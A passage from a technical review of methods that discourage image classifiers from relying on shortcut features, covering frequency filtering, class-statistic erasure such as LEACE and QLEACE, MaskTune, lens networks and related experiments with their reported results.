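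Networks were also trained on one kind of image in PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested on the others. Average accuracy was 46.09% with ordinary training, 65.53% with the low-frequency half alone, 63.31% with the dropout half alone, and 67.91% with the full method. Each half alone gave most of the gain in accuracy, although each raised the false-positive rate on ImageNet-10. Better accuracy on new kinds of image is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using frequency shortcuts.

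### Removing the lowest frequencies everywhere

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* provides more direct evidence that filtering changes what a network uses. The researchers worked with images where texture indicates the label. They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks from random weights. They then removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

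On tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, the retrained networks relied on a more even spread of frequencies, and on higher ones, than ordinary networks did. Part of that shift is automatic, since a network cannot use frequencies that have been filtered out. But accuracy also rose, by up to 10%, so the retrained networks had learned something useful that the ordinary ones had not. For the tissue samples, a ResNet-50 went from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

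Filtering out low frequencies also made the networks more vulnerable to the loss of high ones. Fog mostly changes low frequencies, and removing those improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. On blurred images, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, because the networks now relied on the high frequencies that blur removes. Low frequencies can also carry information that nothing else replaces. Removing them from satellite and galaxy images lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, and a classifier built on CLIP became sharply worse at recognising ground surfaces. The researchers regard the filter as a diagnostic tool and leave a proper remedy to future work.

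### Frequency shortcuts at ImageNet scale

Removing frequencies one at a time for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take an estimated 354 days on one graphics processor. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to about nine days with a search that tests groups of frequencies. The search divides the spectrum into large patches, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures the loss for every class at once. After many random draws, it takes the best selections for each class, splits them into smaller patches and repeats. Six rounds leave about 5% of the frequencies.

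Testing groups of frequencies also finds shortcuts that the earlier maps missed. On ImageNet-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 2% of oxen from the frequencies in the old map and 90% from those in the new one. For airliners, the figures were 8% and 88%. This makes the averages in the comparison of augmentations harder to interpret. AutoAugment's low score could mean that its network needs more frequencies, or that the old search missed the right ones.

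The next table shows the number of classes in the full ImageNet in which each network recognised more than a given share of the images using only 5% of the frequencies. CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers.

| Network | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
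| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Strong frequency shortcuts are therefore uncommon, and the network with the most shortcuts was not the least robust. CCT and the ResNet-50 were about equally accurate on ordinary images, but CCT was more accurate on damaged ones, at 57.7% compared with 48.9%. In all four networks, the classes with shortcuts did better than the others on ordinary and damaged photographs, which keep most of their texture. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, where most of that texture is lost. Some of the advantage on photographs may arise because classes with a distinctive texture are easier to recognise. The clearest case of harm was the class "window screen", for which the ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the filtered images but only 66% of the complete ones.

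Wang and colleagues used the search only to analyse trained networks, so the evidence that filtering makes a network learn other features still comes from smaller datasets, and mostly from work on texture. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10, different runs picked out different frequencies for airplanes, but the filtered images showed similar stripes. A fixed mask that blocks one set of frequencies may therefore leave the network able to recognise the stripes from another.

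## Erasing class averages and covariances from the images

Unlike a frequency mask, erasure guarantees that no predictor of a specified type, however long it is trained, can do better on the edited images than one that ignores them. The simplest erasure methods give all classes the same average image, and stronger ones also make pixels vary together in the same way in every class.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Averaging these lists over a class gives the class mean, which looks like a blurry picture. If most of the ships in a dataset are at sea, the average ship is bluish. The covariance of entries i and j is

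$$\Sigma_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[(x_i-m_i)(x_j-m_j)\big],$$

where m is the class mean. It is positive when the two entries tend to be above their averages together. Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky have a high covariance, while two pixels a stripe's width apart on a zebra tend to have a negative one. The matrix for all pairs has about 9.4 million entries.

Classes with equal means and covariances have the same average squared amplitude at every frequency, because the square of a wave's amplitude is a sum of products of two pixel values. Equalising these statistics would therefore remove, on average, the unusually strong high frequencies that Wang and colleagues found in zebra photographs.

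Neither class averages nor covariances separate core features from shortcuts. The average cow picture may contain both a green background and a faint outline of a cow, and an eraser removes whatever in that average distinguishes cows from the other classes.

### The order in which networks learn class statistics

The reason for targeting these statistics is that networks seem to learn them first. For a linear classifier, this follows from the first training step. Suppose it starts by giving every image the same probabilities p_j, equal to the classes' shares of the data. Gradient descent with step size η then changes the weights for class j by

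$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,p_j\,(m_j-m),$$

where m_j is the mean of class j and m the mean of all images. The classifier therefore begins by learning how the class means differ.

*Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity* (Refinetti et al., 2023) analyses how a single neuron keeps learning after this step. According to the summary of this analysis in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the neuron's boundary depends first on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on statistics that involve three or more pixels at once. Refinetti et al. found the same order in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

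Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones at intervals during training. They reasoned that a network that uses only means and covariances should answer "truck" both for a bird picture that has been given the statistics of truck images and for an image that has those statistics but is otherwise as random as possible.

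For the first test, they edited all the images of one class to give the class the mean and covariances of another, while changing the images as little as possible on average. A simpler edit, which changed mainly the means, replaced each pixel value with the value of the same rank in the target class. A Pekinese edited this way towards "goldfish" is still recognisably a dog, but the grass is slightly darker and its fur has a reddish tint.

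CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the chance rate is 10%, and a network that classifies images correctly despite the edit should assign far fewer than 10% of them to the target class. With the simpler edit, the networks assigned images to the target class more often than chance between about step 16 and step 4,096 of training, and most often around step 512. When both means and covariances were edited, a ConvNeXt V2 assigned over 40% of the images to the target class after 1,024 steps. By the end of training, at step 65,536, the rate had often fallen below chance.

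The random images gave a similar result. Those made from CIFAR-10 statistics look nothing like airplanes or frogs to a person. Accuracy on images with the right pixel values but no relations between pixels peaked early in training, while accuracy on images that also had the right covariances peaked later and higher. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the images with unrelated pixels more accurately than real images.

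The pattern varies between datasets. On SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, no network ever beat chance on random images that matched only the means, perhaps because the digits come in so many colours and fonts. Belrose and colleagues also assembled CIFARNet, a set of 200,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels from ImageNet. On this dataset, accuracy on the random images with matching covariances peaked lower than on CIFAR-10. They suggest that networks may start using complex statistics sooner when images are larger, which would make means and covariances less important for photographs of ordinary size.

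*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in networks that generate images. The cause of this bias is less certain. *Position* (2026) points out that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in natural images may happen to be well described by means and covariances.

These results also give a reason to doubt that erasure will broaden what a network learns. Unlike the digits in Shah and colleagues' joined pictures, means and covariances do not predict every label, so a network that relies on them can still lower its loss by learning more complex statistics. Ordinary networks do this without any erasure, so erasing the simple statistics may only slow early learning.

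### Giving all classes the same mean

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean. A linear classifier gives an image x the scores b + Wx. For losses that are convex in the scores, as the usual one is, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score:

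$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(b+Wx,\,y)\mid y\big]\;\ge\;\ell(b+Wm_y,\,y).$$

If every class mean m_y equals m, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every image the same scores, b + Wm, so a linear classifier can't do better than the best constant one. Conversely, if some class mean differs from m, the first training step above is not zero, and a small enough step in that direction lowers the loss.

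Many edits would make the means equal, including one that turns every image grey. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the images least, measured by the average squared change, among edits that apply a single linear map and a constant shift to every image. With Σ now the covariance matrix of all the images together, it computes

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-m).$$

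Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean and rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. P then keeps only the part of the image that lies in the directions along which the rescaled class means differ. The formula converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the image. The means of ten classes differ along at most nine independent directions, so LEACE removes at most nine of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

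The rescaling makes the edit smaller by using the correlations between pixels. Suppose two pixels each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the class means differ only in the first pixel. Setting that pixel to its average would equalise the means with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead sets it to 0.8 times the second pixel, with both measured relative to their averages. This is the best linear prediction of the first pixel from the second, and it has the same mean in every class because the second pixel does. The average squared change is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

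The original paper applied LEACE to the internal activations of language models to stop them from using concepts such as gender. It left open whether a network trained under such a constraint would get around it by learning nonlinear features, which is the desired outcome when the goal is to make an image classifier learn other features.

### Edits that use the label

LEACE needs labelled images to compute the means, but it applies the same map to every image, whatever its label. An eraser that uses each image's label can make a smaller edit. For two equally common classes whose means differ by δ, it subtracts δ/2 from every image in the class with the higher mean and adds δ/2 to every image in the other. If δ is 0.4 in the two-pixel example, the average squared change is only 0.04.

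The edit has shifted the two classes in opposite directions, and this shift can reveal the label. Suppose a pixel ranges from 0 to 255 in both classes, with means of 120 and 136. After the edit, it ranges from 8 to 263 in the first class and from −8 to 247 in the second, so a pixel that was pure black is now 8 or −8, depending on the label. A neural network can use this difference to tell the classes apart, but a linear classifier cannot.

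EleutherAI, the research group where LEACE originated, advises against training deep networks on images edited this way. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data. The eraser had backfired, meaning that it added information about the label, which the networks learned to use. LEACE itself cannot backfire in this sense, because it applies one fixed map to every image, which cannot add information about the label.

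### Making the covariances equal too

After LEACE, a network can still tell classes apart by their covariances. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to predictors whose scores are polynomials in the pixel values. A quadratic predictor, which can also use products of two pixels, cannot beat a constant guess if and only if all classes share the same mean and covariance matrix.

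Their method, quadratic LEACE or QLEACE, moves every class to a common mean and covariance. The theorem allows any common values, so they choose the ones that minimise the total change. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. If class i makes up a share λ_i of the data, the common mean m̄ is the weighted average of the class means, and the common covariance is the matrix S that satisfies

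$$S=\sum_i\lambda_i\big(S^{1/2}\Sigma_iS^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

There is no general formula for S, but a program can find it by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly. QLEACE then edits each image of class i with the map

$$T_i(x)=\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}S\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}(x-m_i)+\bar m.$$

With a single pixel, the common standard deviation is the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations. The map multiplies each value's distance from its class mean by the common standard deviation divided by the class's own. If two equally common classes both have mean 0 and have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the common value is 2, so the map multiplies values in the first class by 2 and values in the second by 2/3. Both classes then have mean 0 and an average x² of 4, so no quadratic predictor can distinguish them.

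However, if both classes originally ranged from −6 to 6, the first now ranges from −12 to 12 and the second from −4 to 4. Any value outside −4 to 4 must belong to the first class. If that class's values roughly follow a bell curve, about 5% of them are outside that range. A single pixel would rarely reveal the label, but an image has thousands of pixels, and a network can combine them.

Quirke and Belrose make the same argument for whole images. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so all the images lie inside a box with one dimension for each entry in the image. QLEACE stretches this box differently for each class, and a sufficiently flexible network may learn to recognise the resulting shapes. QLEACE's map also depends on the label, so it cannot be applied to unlabelled images.

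They also tried two approximations. The first, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), applies LEACE and then finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average over classes. It deletes that direction from all images, recomputes the covariances and repeats. In the example images from CIFARNet, it deleted 15 of 12,288 dimensions. Because it transforms every image in the same way, the method cannot add information about the label, but it also cannot fully equalize the classes' covariances. With one pixel, multiplying every image by the same factor leaves the second class's standard deviation three times the first's, unless the factor is 0, which erases the pixel.

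The other approximation edits the images directly, using L-BFGS, a faster relative of gradient descent, to adjust every pixel of every training image. It minimises a weighted sum of the squared differences between the class means and the overall mean, the corresponding differences for covariances, and the squared distance from the original images. Pixel values stay between 0 and 255, so the classes do not end up in boxes of different shapes. But the edits depend on the labels, so the argument that LEACE and ALF-QLEACE do not add information does not apply to them. People can still easily recognise the edited images, as they can after LEACE, whereas QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE make images harder to recognise.

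### Measuring how hard the edited images are to learn

Quirke and Belrose trained networks on original and edited versions of CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN. On all three datasets, they used fully connected networks and LeNets, which are small convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, they added two modern designs, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2. They varied the networks' width and depth and averaged the results over five random starts.

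Their measure of difficulty is the description length of the labels, in a form that Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had used to examine what networks represent. Imagine a sender who has images with labels and a receiver who has only the images. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any prediction, which costs log₂K bits each for K classes. Both then train identical networks on these labels. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, where a label that the network gave probability p costs −log₂p bits. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the receiver has every label. With blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

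$$t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where θ_i are the weights after training on the first t_i labels. With ten classes, the first 100 labels cost about 332 bits. If the network then gives the correct label a probability of one half each time, the next 100 cost 100 bits.

A network that learns from few examples soon makes predictions with low loss, so its description length is short. This length is equivalent to the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training images. Marty and colleagues use a different description length, which includes a description of the predictor itself. The measure here leaves out the weights, and a predictor that is hard to learn increases the length because its early predictions are poor.

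The table gives the description lengths for CIFAR-10 after rescaling every pixel and colour channel to mean 0 and variance 1. Quirke and Belrose give no unit, so the lengths are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Network | Original | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
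| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

The results for the fully connected network follow the theory. Equalising the means increased the description length by 19%, and equalising the covariances as well increased it by 60%. The gradient-based edit had a smaller effect than QLEACE, which suggests that it left some quadratic information in the images.

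LEACE lengthened the description for every network, and Quirke and Belrose call it reliable. But for the ConvNeXt V2 in the table, the increase was only 2%, about as large as the variation between random starts. Wider networks did not overcome the effect of LEACE. Beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 units per layer, extra width did not shorten the description for either the original or the edited images. LEACE also slowed learning on SVHN, although the earlier tests with random images had suggested that class means did not help networks learn that dataset. Either the means help in a way those tests did not detect, or equalising them also slows learning in another way.

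### Backfiring

The ConvNeXt V2 learned to classify QLEACE images far more easily than the original images, even though QLEACE had removed all linear and quadratic information about the label. Its description length was 1.67 on the QLEACE images, about a third of the figure for the originals.

In the early epochs (passes through the data), QLEACE slowed the ConvNeXt and Swin networks more than any other method. After about 16 epochs the loss dropped sharply, and both finished with a lower loss than on the original images. For the Swin networks, the slow start outweighed the late drop, so their description length was still longer than on the originals. The overall figure of 9.08 in the table therefore does not reflect the backfiring. QLEACE also backfired for fully connected networks with two or three layers on CIFARNet, but not for those in the table on CIFAR-10.

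The delay is consistent with the networks eventually learning to detect the shapes of the stretched boxes, or some other trace of the label-dependent maps. No experiment isolates which trace they used. One test would be to clip the edited pixels to a common range and see whether the advantage disappears, though clipping would also restore some of the covariance differences.

For someone trying to replace a shortcut, an erasure that backfires is worse than leaving the shortcut in. A shortcut such as grass still predicts "cow" in most new photographs, whereas the trace that QLEACE leaves predicts the label well in edited images but is absent from new ones, because applying the map requires knowing the label. Black squares and seams can also mislead a network, but they do not reveal the label when they are placed without regard to it.

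A validation loss this low would be hard to explain unless the validation images carried the trace too. Quirke and Belrose do not say how they edited those images, but they presumably used the true labels. Anyone who validates on images edited the same way would see excellent results and have no warning that the network will fail in use.

### When erasing more makes learning easier

ALF-QLEACE begins with LEACE and then deletes further information, so one would expect it to make learning harder than LEACE alone. In most of the experiments it had a smaller effect. With the ConvNeXt V2 in the table, the description was even slightly shorter than for the original images, at 4.92 against 5.09. This can't be backfiring, because ALF-QLEACE adds no information about the label. (In their conclusion, Quirke and Belrose mention backfiring in all their quadratic methods, but their results show it only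 for QLEACE.)

They suggest that deleting these directions makes the data better suited to training, much as data augmentation does. Covariances tend to differ most between classes in directions where images vary a lot, such as overall brightness. Large differences in variance between directions slow gradient descent. In a linear model with squared loss, the step size must be small enough for the direction with the largest variance. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, the error in the second shrinks by at most about 2% per step. Deleting the first direction would allow much larger steps. The optimiser in these experiments adapts its step sizes, which weakens the effect but may not remove it.

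If this explanation is right, normalising the images beforehand should remove much of the advantage. It did for the fully connected network and the LeNet, for which ALF-QLEACE was then harder than LEACE, as expected. ALF-QLEACE was still easier for the ConvNeXt V2, and the Swin V2 results varied too much between random starts to tell. Quirke and Belrose describe the outcome as ambiguous. The test was also incomplete, because rescaling single pixels does not equalise the variance of patterns that involve many pixels. Even when every pixel has a variance of 1, brightness still varies far more than fine detail.

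They report that the gradient-based edit has a similar advantage over LEACE in convolutional networks. In the table, though, that edit makes the images harder for every network to learn than LEACE does.

### Slower learning and different features

A longer description shows that a network needs more examples, but it doesn't show what the network learns from them. The network may learn the same complex features as an ordinary network, but later. It may learn features that an ordinary network leaves unused, which is the goal of the erasure. Or it may learn less of everything and memorise the rest of the training data. Final losses were higher after LEACE, so whatever the networks learned did not fully make up for the erased class means.

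Quirke and Belrose were studying the speed of learning, and they report no test that would distinguish these cases. After training networks on erased images, they did not test them on unedited ones, or suppress texture, shape or colour to see what the networks relied on. None of their datasets contained a known shortcut whose removal they could check.

A network trained on LEACE images has not learned to ignore the deleted directions, just as one trained on grey images has not learned to ignore colour, so evaluating it on unedited images would need some care. With LEACE and ALF-QLEACE, a practitioner can avoid this mismatch between training and evaluation images by applying the same map to new images. The gradient-based method produces no such map, so if the validation images were left unedited, part of its longer description may come from the mismatch.

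Equal means and covariances also do not guarantee that a shortcut is gone. A small watermark at a random position in every picture of one class barely changes the class mean, because the mark covers any given pixel in only a few pictures. QLEACE would correct for these slight average differences but leave the mark recognisable. Its guarantee covers linear and quadratic predictors, not a convolutional network that can detect the mark at any position.

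Image size is a practical obstacle. At 64 × 64 pixels, a covariance matrix has about 150 million entries. At 224 × 224, a common size for ImageNet networks, it would have nearly 23 billion and take up about 90 gigabytes. The computation grows with the sixth power of the image's width, so it would take over 1,800 times as long as at 64 × 64. QLEACE also assumes that each class's covariance matrix has full rank, which requires more images per class than there are numbers in an image. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, and each image would consist of about 150,000 numbers at 224 × 224.

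Internal representations are much smaller than images, and later erasure methods have concentrated on them. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes match, not just their means and covariances. *MANCE* (2026) first applies LEACE, then removes the directions in which the covariances of two classes differ most, and then starts its own nonlinear erasure. It works on representations of 768 to 5,376 numbers. Both methods remove information from a representation that a model has already learned. EleutherAI suspects that label-dependent erasure is also most useful on such representations, because a model with frozen weights cannot learn to exploit the traces the erasure leaves. Such a model also cannot learn new features to replace the erased ones.

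## Letting a trained network choose what to hide

Erasure removes the statistics that differ between classes, whether or not a network would have used them. Another family of methods starts from a network that has learned the task and hides whatever that network relies on, so that no person has to name the feature. All of them are versions of one loop:

1. Train a network on the labelled images.
2. For each image, find what the network's answer depended on most.
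3. Hide that part or property and keep the label.
4. Train on the altered images.

If the first network recognises cows by the grass around them, the loop should hide the grass, so that a network trained on the altered images has to use the cow itself. But the same loop hides the cows' heads if the first network relies on those.

### Masking the most important region

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) goes through the loop once. After ordinary training, it computes a heat map for each training image with xGradCAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each position contributed to the network's answer. It then sets to zero the parts of the image where the heat map is more than two standard deviations above its average. A threshold of one standard deviation removed too much of the image, and three removed too little. Finally, it trains the same network for one more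 pass, using only the masked images and a very small step size. With larger steps or more passes, the network forgot the features it had learned first.

The first test of MaskTune used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. A small blue square appeared in the top left corner of 99% of the training images in the first class and 1% of those in the second. In one test set, the squares appeared only on the digits 5 to 9, so they always indicated the wrong class. MaskTune did much better on this set than both ordinary training and a control that masked random areas. The choice of region to mask therefore mattered, at least for a compact shortcut in a fixed place.

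The table gives accuracy on photographs, using a ResNet-50. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and has test versions with altered backgrounds.

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | MaskTune (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blond or dark hair, worst group | 47.2 | 78.0 |
| Blond or dark hair, average | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds, average | 94.0 | 93.0 |
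| ImageNet-9, unaltered | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| ImageNet-9, background from the same class | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet-9, random background | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet-9, no background | 85.6 | 88.1 |

The result for hair colour is the most impressive, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues didn't use information about which images showed men, in training or in choosing settings. Under the same restriction, four other methods scored between 24% and 55% on the worst group. The penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues scored 83%, but its settings were chosen using group labels.

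The gain on Waterbirds is smaller than the effect of cleaning the data. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found land birds labelled as waterbirds and backgrounds that already contained other birds, and corrected both. Ordinary training on the corrected images reached 80.8% on the worst group, compared with a published figure of 60% for the original images, although differences in training may explain part of the improvement. On ImageNet-9, accuracy rose for every kind of altered background, but the accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds only shrank from 14.2 points to 12.5, so most of the reliance on the background remained.

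They also offer a proof that masking leads to a more complex network, assuming that training always finds the simplest network that fits the data. The proof shows only that the second network is at least as complex as the first, which would also be true if the two were identical. They expect masking to fail when a shortcut, such as a faint tint from one hospital's scanner, is spread thinly over the whole picture, because no region stands out.

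The masks could also reveal the label. xGradCAM explains the network's prediction, which is nearly always correct on training images, so the position of the blank patch may differ systematically between classes. Tests on unmasked images suggest that this did little harm, but they do not measure it.

### A second network that alters the image

*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) uses a second network, called a lens, to hide features from the main one. The main network trains on tasks whose labels can be generated automatically. In one task, a program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the main network has to identify the angle. This is meant to teach it about objects, since a person would use the position of a dog's head and legs. But the network can also use the orientation of a watermark in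 the corner, which requires no knowledge of dogs.

The lens receives the image x and returns an altered version L(x) of the same size, which goes to the main network. The main network trains to lower its loss on the task, and the lens trains at the same time to lower

$$-\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-L(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term rewards the lens when the main network fails. The second penalises changes to the pixels, so the lens scores best by altering whatever harms the main network's performance most for the least change to the image. A large λ permits only slight alterations.

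To check that this removes shortcuts, Minderer and colleagues added one to the CIFAR-10 images, either a small arrow in a corner or a shift between the colour channels like that caused by a poor camera lens. They trained the main network on the rotation task, froze it, and then trained a simple classifier on its activations to recognise the ten classes. The classifier's accuracy was 81.8% without an added shortcut. The arrow reduced it to 17.8%, and the lens network raised it to 76.8%. With the shifted colours, accuracy was 19.3% without the lens network and 73.5% with it.

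On ordinary ImageNet photographs the gains were much smaller, between 1.8 and 3.7 percentage points over four tasks with the best of five values of λ. A standard adversarial attack, which changes the pixels with a single gradient step and needs no second network, gained between 1.0 and 2.1 points. The lens's advantage was clearer when the classifier had to recognise scenes in another dataset, where the lens gained at least 1.2 points on every task and the single-step attack lost accuracy on two of the four.

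Subtracting the lens's output from the original picture shows what the lens has hidden. When the task was to match altered copies of the same photograph, the lens changed the overall colour, the shortcut that SimCLR's designers had removed by hand. When the task was to judge the relative position of two patches, it changed the coloured fringes along sharp edges, a by-product of camera optics that had surprised earlier researchers. When Minderer and colleagues added a lens to SimCLR itself, it learned some of the same distortions that had been designed by hand but did not improve accuracy on ImageNet.

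The form of the penalty affects which shortcuts the lens can remove. A squared penalty is summed over all the pixels, so even a slight colour shift across the whole picture incurs a large penalty. Minderer and colleagues think this is probably why the lens could not replace one of the usual colour corrections.

In the rotation task, the lens hid watermarks, but it also hid the heads and feet of animals. At the highest λ shown for a picture of a dog, it was already changing the eyes and nose. This does little harm when the labels are only a means of getting the network to learn, since nobody needs to know how far a photograph has been turned. It would matter more if the network were being trained to recognize dogs. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes the lens as restricted to learning without human labels and proposes a similar design for classifiers with ordinary labels.

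### Searching for regions that change the answer

A heat map shows roughly where the evidence for an answer lies, but removing that area may not change the answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search directly for regions whose removal does. They call the method subset-selected counterfactual augmentation, and it works on one image at a time:

1. Pick a rival class at random from the wrong classes that the network scores highest. For a goose, this might be a coot.
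2. Divide the image into regions. Add regions to a set S one by one, each time choosing the one that most increases a score F(S), until the network changes its answer or the set contains 20 regions.
3. Replace the chosen regions with a mixture of a version that keeps only low frequencies (half), a blurred version (a quarter) and the average colour (a quarter).
4. Keep the altered image only if the correct class has lost some of its lead over the others but is still ahead.
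5. Train on the originals and the altered images together, with a weight of 0.03 on the loss for the altered ones.

With p_y and p_c for the probabilities of the correct and the rival class, the score is

$$F(S)=\lambda_1\big[p_c(I\setminus S)+1-p_c(S)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-p_y(I\setminus S)+p_y(S)\big],$$

where I∖S is the image without the chosen regions and S is those regions alone. A high score means that the regions by themselves look like a goose and the rest of the picture looks like a coot. In the best setting, λ₁ was four times λ₂.

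Step 4 helps keep the label correct, because an image the network still classifies correctly probably still shows a goose. But it also rejects the most useful images when the network depends entirely on a shortcut. If blurring the grass makes the network classify a cow as a horse, step 4 excludes the altered image from the training set. The method is better suited to a network that can recognize several parts of an object but relies too heavily on one of them, which is the case Chen and colleagues mainly have in mind.

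The table gives accuracy before and after for networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-S contains sketches.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen CLIP | 71.4 → 77.1 | 31.6 → 49.7 | 33.9 → 38.0 |
| ViT-B, all weights trained | 79.0 → 81.5 | 37.1 → 40.8 | 25.1 → 26.7 |
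| ResNet-101, all weights trained | 79.0 → 78.9 | 36.8 → 38.4 | 25.7 → 26.8 |

The 18-point gain in the first row cannot come from new features, because CLIP's weights were frozen. Only the last layer could change, and it can only reweight features that CLIP had already learned. The baseline also looks weak. In 2021, CLIP's developers reported about 76% on ImageNet for a linear classifier on the same network, so part of the gain may be due to a poorly trained baseline.

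Chen and colleagues also measured how much each step contributed for this network. On ImageNet-R, the search for regions added 3.1 points and the three-part filling added the other 14.9. They did not test the same filling on random regions, so blurring any part of the picture might have produced most of the gain. The search does seem better than a heat map for choosing regions. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, accuracy was 89.5% with ordinary training, 90.0% with regions from a heat map and 91.1% with regions from the search. The full method took 54% more training time.

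The two networks whose weights could all change gained between 1 and 4 points on renditions and sketches. These results are more relevant here, but they measure accuracy, not which features the networks used.

### Hiding activations instead of pixels

A mask on an image hides everything in the area it covers, so it cannot hide only a feature such as colour or texture. Inside a network, however, colour and shape may be in different feature maps, in which case a method can mute one and leave the other.

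*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced representation self-challenging, which hides the features the network relies on most at each training step. The method computes the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to each activation just before the final classifier. A large gradient means that a small increase in that activation would raise the score a lot. The method sets the activations with the largest gradients to zero, typically the top third, and trains the network to predict the label from the rest. Dropout, by contrast, zeroes units at random. Self-challenging zeroes either whole feature maps or whole positions, and only for some of the images in each batch. It zeroes nothing at test time.

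Huang and colleagues reported that self-challenging raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on PACS from about 79% to 85% when the network was trained on three kinds of image and tested on the fourth. The advantage may be due to tuning. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) gave many methods the same budget for choosing settings, self-challenging and ordinary training both reached about 85% on PACS with a ResNet-50.

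The feature sieve in Tiwari and Shenoy's *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) identifies easy features by how early they appear in a network. Tiwari and Shenoy assume that a network computes simple features in its early layers and that these spread through the later ones, leaving little room for more complex ones. The sieve attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer and alternates between two kinds of training step. The first trains the extra classifier to predict the label using only the features already available in that layer. The second trains the early layers so that the extra classifier gives every label the same probability. Meanwhile the full network keeps training on the label, and has to predict it from features that the extra classifier could not use.

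When one small classifier fails, the easy feature may still be present in a form that this classifier has not yet learned to detect, so the two steps have to alternate. Tiwari and Shenoy reported relative accuracy gains of about 11% on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs, and about 3% on photographs of human actions in unusual settings. These are percentages of the earlier accuracy, so the gains in percentage points are smaller.

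### Rewriting images to keep what a robust network uses

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues reversed the procedure in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), using a trained network to select what to keep and letting everything else become random. The network had been adversarially trained, so small changes to the pixels could not easily make it misclassify an image.

A feature is called robust if it still predicts the label after the most damaging small change to the image. A non-robust feature also predicts the label on new images, but a small change can make it predict the wrong one. People generally cannot see non-robust features, so an attack can make a network mistake a frog for a truck while the picture looks unchanged to a person.

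To rewrite a picture of a frog, they chose another training image at random, perhaps a ship. They then adjusted the ship's pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last internal activations were close to those for the frog, and labelled the result "frog". If g stands for these activations and x for the frog, the new image minimises

$$\lVert g(x_{\text{new}})-g(x)\rVert .$$

The features that the robust network uses now match the frog, while the rest are left over from the ship. Because the starting image was chosen at random, those leftover features are on average unrelated to the label.

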